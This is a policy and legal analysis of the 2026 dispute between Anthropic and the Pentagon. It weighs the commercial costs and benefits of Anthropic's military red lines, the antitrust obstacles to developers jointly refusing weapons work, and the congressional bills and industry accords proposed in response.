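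Anthropic also said that in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that it disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. The episode affected far more customers than the loss of the Pentagon did. A rival would want to know whether the refusal had made the restrictions more likely, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. Hegseth's department didn't impose them, but he used the occasion to celebrate having "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever".

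Anthropic has fought in two federal courts since March, which is expensive by ordinary standards, but its legal fees are very unlikely to approach the value of the contracts at stake.

### The rush to Claude

Consumers responded almost immediately. On 28 February, the day after the deadline, Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American chart, according to LightSource. It overtook ChatGPT just after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, and some ChatGPT customers said they were moving to Claude. Axios was still describing the surge several days later. Download rankings measure new installations over a short period, so they don't show how many people kept using Claude or paid for it.

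Downloads also matter less to Anthropic than they would to a company that sells mainly to the public. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Most of these are businesses and programmers who send requests to Claude from their own software. People who installed the free app in protest added nothing to that revenue. Some may later have recommended Claude at work, but their employers would still have compared price and quality.

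Opinion polls are similarly limited, because a large majority of people could oppose mass domestic surveillance while very few choose an AI supplier on that basis. A rival would learn more from how many paying customers left ChatGPT in March and how many had returned by the summer.

The refusal may have helped Anthropic hire, since hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google had publicly supported its position, and Michael suspected the company of using the dispute to recruit. But AI researchers also move for money, colleagues and computing power, so someone who joined Anthropic in April could have both admired the refusal and expected the company's shares to rise.

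### How much growth came from the refusal?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). By the end of September, it had reached $33.2 billion for the year. The same reports mention a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half. Most of it was an accounting adjustment made because the company had become more valuable, and the penalty did not cause the loss.

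*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue. Working backwards gives revenue of a little under $5 billion in the first quarter and between $11 billion and $12 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter immediately after the government penalised the company.

The refusal may have contributed less to this growth than the timing suggests. Anthropic held the same red lines in the third quarter, when growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models, which many users found disappointing at a time when OpenAI's had improved. He also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and a possible summer lull. If model quality explains the slowdown, it probably also explains much of the earlier boom. Claude Code, the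 company's programming assistant, was already bringing in billions of dollars a year when the dispute began.

Fast growth doesn't show that the penalty was harmless, either. Revenue for the first nine months was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $3 billion in sales, the multiple would otherwise have been about 14. Nobody could detect that difference from the totals alone, so Rao's forecast of multiple billions in lost sales could have come true.

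Rao had also warned that the penalty would undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. One firm, 1789 Capital, did abandon an investment. In late May, however, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November it went public at $83 a share, above its proposed price range, and raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The shares closed 17% above that price on their first day, when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

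The prospectus described the Pentagon dispute, which evidently didn't deter the investors who bought those shares. They didn't necessarily buy because of the red lines, though. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had initially raised $75 billion in June, and xAI had accepted unrestricted military use. The comparison is loose because SpaceX also has a large rocket business, but investors were clearly willing to finance companies on both sides of the question.

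| Effect | Size | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year, by Anthropic's estimate | From March; still in force in December |
| Removal from classified work | About 90% by 10 September | Still in force in December |
| Ban on civilian agencies | Over $100 million in expected sales at one agency | Four weeks, though some customers had already switched |
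| Doubts among private customers | About $200 million in disrupted, paused or reduced deals | Reported in March; later recovery unclear |
| Lead in Apple's app chart | First place from 28 February | At least several days |
| Access to investors' money | $65 billion in May, over $81.3 billion in November | No sign of lasting harm |

### Could another developer expect the same?

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the government's business. The half a billion dollars it had hoped for from the public sector in 2026 equaled about three days of its third-quarter revenue. By Kedrosky's figures, Anthropic earned roughly twice that amount in interest on its cash in the first half of the year. OpenAI and Google could also survive without the Pentagon, but a start-up that builds mainly for armed forces would be refusing its main customer.

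Anthropic also had a product that many businesses thought was the best available. Customers worried about the designation had to consider that switching would mean using a worse programming assistant. If a developer with a weaker model had refused, those customers could have easily switched and avoided the problem. The government could have replaced that developer more easily too. Claude had been on classified networks since June 2024, and the Pentagon needed more than six months to remove it.

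The public reward may be even harder to repeat. Because OpenAI signed so quickly, people who disliked what the government had done could switch from OpenAI to Anthropic. If OpenAI had also refused, far fewer customers would have had a reason to switch. A company that refused in April would also have had to compete for attention with a story already two months old.

A long record on safety probably helped Anthropic's refusal look sincere, but customers don't seem to have examined that record closely. Axios reported that, in the same week as the ultimatum, Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called this the most striking example of a company giving in to competition, because Anthropic had always talked "such a big game about safety". Another developer might therefore benefit from a refusal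 without a spotless record, though one that had never shown any interest in limits would have more trouble explaining its refusal.

OpenAI may have had more to gain from refusing than Anthropic did, or at least more to lose by accepting. Consumers can leave ChatGPT in a minute, much faster than a business can replace a model it has built software around. That would help explain why OpenAI reopened its contract within days of the criticism. It also means that Anthropic's revenue is a poor guide to what public approval would be worth to a company that depends more on individual subscribers.

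A cautious executive at a rival company could also conclude that Anthropic had escaped a disaster. Anthropic relies on competitors for much of its computing power, as The Register observed in a passage that Tsai quotes, and large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google also work for the Pentagon. If they had obeyed Hegseth's wider ban before Lin suspended it, Anthropic might have been unable to run Claude at all.

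The other developers also made their choices before most of the good news for Anthropic. When Google signed on 27 April, its managers could see Claude's success on the app chart and Lin's injunction, but also a forecast of billions in lost sales and an appeals court's decision to let the second designation stand. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round came a month later.

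## Could developers agree on common limits, or must a law set them?

Developers that compete for military business would take a serious legal risk by agreeing to refuse the same uses. They can lawfully announce similar limits separately or lobby together for a law, but neither stops a competitor from accepting the work. A statute could bind every supplier. Senators had proposed such limits for the annual defence bill, which Congress had still not enacted in early December 2026.

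### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without any weighing and whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output are normally in this category, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

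Group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, are harder to classify. The Supreme Court once treated most of them as illegal per se, but since the 1980s it has mainly reserved that treatment for boycotts meant to harm a competitor, for instance by cutting off its supplies.

Suppose that in February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed an agreement not to license their models for weapons that attack without a human decision. They would not have been trying to hurt a competitor, which is a good argument against treating the agreement as automatically illegal under antitrust law. But they were direct competitors that had most of the frontier models the Pentagon wanted, and they would have been agreeing not to compete on a term that mattered to their customer.

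Developers could not have relied on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ethical rule against competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not justify their agreement by calling competition dangerous. Developers would be making much the same argument if they said that competition for contracts would put unreliable models into weapons.

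*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is closer to the Pentagon dispute because the customer was a government. About a hundred lawyers regularly defended poor people in the criminal courts of Washington, D.C., at hourly rates set by the city. In 1983 most of them agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more, and the city gave in within about two weeks. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that the increase gave poor defendants better lawyers. It still held the boycott illegal per se, because competitors had withheld their services to get a higher price.

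An ethical refusal differs from the lawyers' boycott because the developers would not be asking for more money. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court had protected a boycott by black residents of a Mississippi county who stopped buying from white merchants to demand equal treatment. It distinguished the lawyers' case because the lawyers stood to profit. A developer that turns down weapons work gives up income for a principle, as a boycotter does. But unlike the Mississippi residents, it competes for the business it refuses, and the agreement would protect it commercially by keeping its main rivals from taking the contract.

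A court would probably apply the rule of reason to such an agreement, but the developers could easily lose anyway. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, saying that insurers might misread them and harm patients. The Court did not treat the refusal as automatically illegal but still ruled against the dentists.

### What carries over from a development pause

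Felstead's article is about whether developers could agree to pause work on more powerful models, and does not discuss weapons. Much of the analysis still applies to a joint refusal to allow certain military uses, since the companies are the same and *Professional Engineers* is an obstacle to both agreements. Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, monitoring and consequences for defecting, are evidence of an unlawful agreement. The same is true of a joint refusal, which would be easier to prove the more it assured each developer that the others would comply.

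A shared military limit would restrict trade much less than a pause. Developers would still release models and sell them to everyone, including the Pentagon for other work. But refusing to supply weapons looks more like a boycott, because it falls mainly on one buyer, while a pause treats all customers alike. That buyer, the Pentagon, is part of the same government as the Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act.

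A company's lawyers might advise against an agreement even if they expected to win an antitrust case. Felstead mentions years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials choose not to. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked for protection for safety work. Clear guidance would help, but it would not bind courts or the states, and nothing suggests that this administration would extend it to a refusal of military work.

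### Separate commitments and conditional promises

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so each developer can publish its own red lines, even if it knows its rivals are considering the same ones and hopes they will adopt them. Felstead sees little legal risk in purely voluntary pauses for this reason. But when commitments are separate, each company can interpret or abandon its own, as OpenAI did when it said it shared Anthropic's limits and signed a contract with a looser one on weapons.

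Companies also have to be careful about how they arrive at matching positions. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors that had adopted joint terms proposed in a letter naming them all as recipients. The February letter from Google and OpenAI staff asked both companies' leaders to stand together. If both companies had then refused the Pentagon in identical words, a hostile prosecutor might have cited the letter as evidence of an agreement. The companies could have answered that each had its own reasons, which would probably have been enough unless their executives had also discussed their response with each other. Employees have more freedom than their employers because American antitrust law largely exempts unions.

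A conditional promise, in which a company says it will hold as long as the others do, is more reassuring than a separate commitment. Anthropic moved towards such promises on safety in 2026. In the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, it dropped its pledge never to train a model without guaranteeing the safety measures in advance. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, telling TIME that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a June essay, the Anthropic Institute said the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. The institute also said a credible pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

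Anthropic kept its two military red lines at some cost in the same week it dropped the safety pledge, so PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, goes too far in concluding that voluntary commitments are worthless. The two commitments differed in purpose and in how much Anthropic risked by keeping them. If Anthropic had slowed development alone while rivals carried on, it could have lost its position in the whole market without making the world any safer. Refusing the Pentagon cost it a small share of revenue and at least kept its own model out of work it objected to.

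In the two-company example with r = 4, credible conditional promises solve the problem, because neither company has to risk holding alone. With r = 2, there would need to be a penalty for breaking the promises. In either case, a classified contract makes it hard to tell whether the condition has been met.

A conditional promise would have had another drawback in February. If developers had promised to refuse only as long as everyone did, xAI's agreement would have released them immediately. If the condition had covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the Pentagon would have known that persuading one of them to sign would release the other two. When each developer refuses unconditionally, the customer can't release the others by persuading one to sign.

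Public conditional statements can also cause legal trouble. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a call that the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission later accused Valassis of inviting its rival to collude, and Valassis settled. The Commission used its own statute, which does not require an agreement between companies, because an invitation nobody has accepted is not yet an agreement. A statement about weapons is much further from price-fixing, but a company would still be safer explaining its policy to the public than describing what it wants from named competitors.

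### Standard terms and joint lobbying

Developers could also use the same contract wording without agreeing to insist on it. In *Paramount Famous Lasky Corp. v. United States* (1930), the Supreme Court ruled against ten film distributors, which had about 60% of the business, because they had agreed to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract. If a university or a bar association published a model clause on autonomous weapons, with definitions and exceptions for missile defence, each developer could decide alone whether to propose it. The language Alex Turner drafted for Google could have been a starting point.

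A common clause might also benefit the Pentagon, because commanders would not have to follow a different list of forbidden uses for each supplier. The Pentagon could write the clause itself and offer it to every developer. Sellers that individually accept a customer's standard terms have not conspired with each other, so Altman's request that all developers get the same terms was a lawful way to seek a common limit. It could succeed only if the Pentagon was willing to accept one.

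Joint lobbying has the strongest legal protection. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors have been free to campaign together for a law, even one that would restrict trade. The Washington lawyers could have campaigned together for higher fees, and broke the law only by stopping work together to get them. Developers can likewise jointly ask Congress to ban certain weapons, though they may not be able to jointly refuse to supply them. Such a campaign could also succeed without xAI. But Congress works slowly, and the Pentagon was already putting "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

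### Should companies jointly constrain an elected government?

Some people would object to a joint refusal even if antitrust law allowed it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* argues that a state should control the limits on its military systems, including when a model refuses and when the military switches versions, because the state remains legally accountable for what its forces do. On this view, a commander whose choices depend on a supplier's policies has lost some authority, even if the supplier means no harm and the commander still gives every order.

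A joint refusal would deliberately defeat that paper's remedy, which is to make models replaceable. Three or four unelected chief executives could decide which lawful military operations may use the best technology. People who welcome that power when companies use it against surveillance might object if the same companies jointly refused to help defend an ally.

The usual reply is that any seller may decline a sale. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a company's general freedom to choose its customers. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, told Government Executive (2026) that it was reasonable to expect "from any contractor" some standards for what the military should and shouldn't do, and that such standards helped the United States with its allies. A refusal also leaves the government free to build its own model, download one or pass a law. The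 "any lawful use" requirement itself came from a Pentagon memorandum, and Congress never voted on it.

This reply works well for one company and less well for several acting together. A worker's right to turn down a job doesn't give employers a right to agree among themselves whom to hire, and antitrust law similarly treats joint decisions differently from separate ones. Asking Congress for a limit avoids the objection, because elected representatives then decide.

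The right to decline also gives a company little protection if the government can ruin it for declining. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have barred federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. According to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, it failed 16–25 along party lines. In the two-company example, the amendment would have lowered P, the penalty for holding alone, but it would not have limited what any willing supplier could sell.

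### What a statute would change

A statute would apply the same limit to every supplier's contract, including xAI's, because the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause excludes whatever the law forbids. If Congress banned agencies from using AI to profile residents with purchased phone records, for example, no contract would permit that use. The ban would also cover models the military had downloaded. Developers would not need to trust one another or find out what competitors had signed. Felstead adds that companies obeying a legal mandate are plainly not conspiring, though he thinks Congress is unlikely to mandate a pause soon.

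Senators began drafting limits soon after the government penalised Anthropic. In March, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) described Senator Adam Schiff's plans. By the end of June, senators had introduced six bills on military AI, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares. Most regulate how the Pentagon uses AI but not its contract terms.

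| Measure | Main limit | Exception or weakness | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans AI nuclear launch decisions, tracking people in the US, and autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment | The defense secretary can waive the weapons ban | Not law; the Senate draft includes similar bans |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Makes a named commander accountable for each attack or type of attack | Permits autonomous weapons | Not law |
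| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Requires testing and human judgment according to risk | Exempts some supervised weapons if Congress does not object | Not law; main basis of the Senate draft |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Requires audits and human review; bans AI in nuclear targeting | Allows late notice to Congress | Not law |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Three bans, plus reviews and testing | Keeps the word "appropriate" | Committee approved it in June; not law |
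| House defence bill | Orders a new Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons | Leaves most details to the Pentagon | House passed its bill by October; not law |
| Liccardo amendment | Bars blacklisting of companies that refuse | Would not limit military uses | Failed in committee |

The other two Senate bills are both Kelly's. One is on human responsibility for weapons, and the other, with the Republican Tom Cotton, would order a study of how AI affects soldiers' skills.

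Slotkin's bill is the closest to Anthropic's red lines. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Slotkin's office, presents the bill as compatible with adopting military AI quickly. To waive the weapons ban, the secretary would have to cite extraordinary circumstances and show that the system makes no more errors than trained people doing the same job. That comparison could rule out some systems. Just Security notes that in early trials, the Maven software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

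Critics disagree about whether the bill's wording would restrain anyone. One told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" human judgment undefined was a loophole that would probably make the law meaningless. Another thought the exceptions were strict, but conceded that the Pentagon would find a way around Congress if it was determined to.

### The Senate's defence bill

The most promising vehicle for legal limits was the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Republican majority accepted text based mainly on the bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it does not reject autonomous weapons.

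According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

On weapons, the draft would go further than Directive 3000.09 but not as far as Anthropic's red line. It repeats the directive's flexible standard and also requires that people be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it, and that the system record how it chose targets. An hour-long drone hunt for vehicles would probably remain legal if an operator could watch it and call it off. Anthropic's red line would forbid using the company's current models for the same mission, because no person chooses each vehicle.

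The surveillance ban, as Bloomberg Law describes it, seems to cover an agency that builds profiles of a city's residents from purchased phone records. It might be broader than OpenAI's contract, where coverage depends on whether the tracking was deliberate. But Liang considers the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, and Just Security says it prohibits "certain" surveillance activities. The ban's effect would depend on its definitions and exceptions.

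A statute would be harder to undo than the directive because the Pentagon could not weaken it alone. A provision Kelly added would codify the 2023 directive, which Trump had just ordered the Pentagon to revise (Small Wars Journal, 2026). If it passed, OpenAI would no longer have to argue about which year's policy its contract refers to. Lawyers still disagree about how firm the draft is. According to Just Security, the draft's weapons ban is stronger than Slotkin's because it has no waiver. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the draft does not mention the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use it.

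The bans would not cover the military's main current use of language models. In a June court filing described by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. The draft would require training and testing for AI used in targeting, but it would not limit the pace or set a minimum time for an officer to check a suggestion.

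The House took a lighter approach. Its draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and would require the policy to cover certain subjects, including who is responsible for each use of force. It would also create a programme for reporting AI failures. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version.

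A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December and not yet enacted by Congress, may not include the Senate committee's limits. Provisions are often dropped at this stage, and Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported the next day that some unrelated ones had been. The December text also promotes autonomy, with sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on the autonomy of uncrewed ships.

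### Procurement rules, states and other countries

The previous year's defence act is already law, but it mostly requires information and planning. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must develop a common framework for assessing its AI models, including whether they comply with ethical principles. The framework is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Congress set no minimum standards, and a system with fewer than 500 users a year does not count as major. A model that a small intelligence unit used to build profiles of Americans could therefore be exempt from the mandatory assessment.

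The same act bans the Pentagon from using certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, so Congress can evidently restrict the military's choice of models. It could also require every AI contract to include a particular limit on surveillance or weapons, which would prevent suppliers from competing by offering weaker terms.

The executive branch has moved in the opposite direction, through Hegseth's "any lawful use" requirement and draft procurement rules to the same effect. Trump's June memorandum also gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. It's unclear how this fits with the slower framework Congress ordered.

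States can do little about military contracts, because they generally cannot tell the federal government what to buy or how to use it. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to report on safety, but these laws do not restrict how the Pentagon uses a model. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress dropped an attempt to override state AI laws from last year's defence bill and might try again in this year's, so even these reporting requirements may not last.

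The European Union's AI Act does not set limits on military use either, because it excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army can therefore buy a targeting system without meeting the act's requirements, although it must still follow the law of war and national rules.

### The two accords of autumn 2026

Developers signed common commitments in 2026, but not on military use. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion, six companies, including Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company could meet all of these and still supply a model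 for any lawful use.

The accord has no legal force, though webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signers left open the possibility of making it law later. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

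Antitrust law evidently did not stop these competitors from signing the same document when the White House convened them. Federal prosecutors are unlikely to object to commitments that the White House requested, and audits do not restrict what a company sells. A joint limit on military use would have neither advantage, because it would restrict what the companies sell to the same government that convened them.

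Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and the US government did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limits on risk. The reported commitments also do not address military use.
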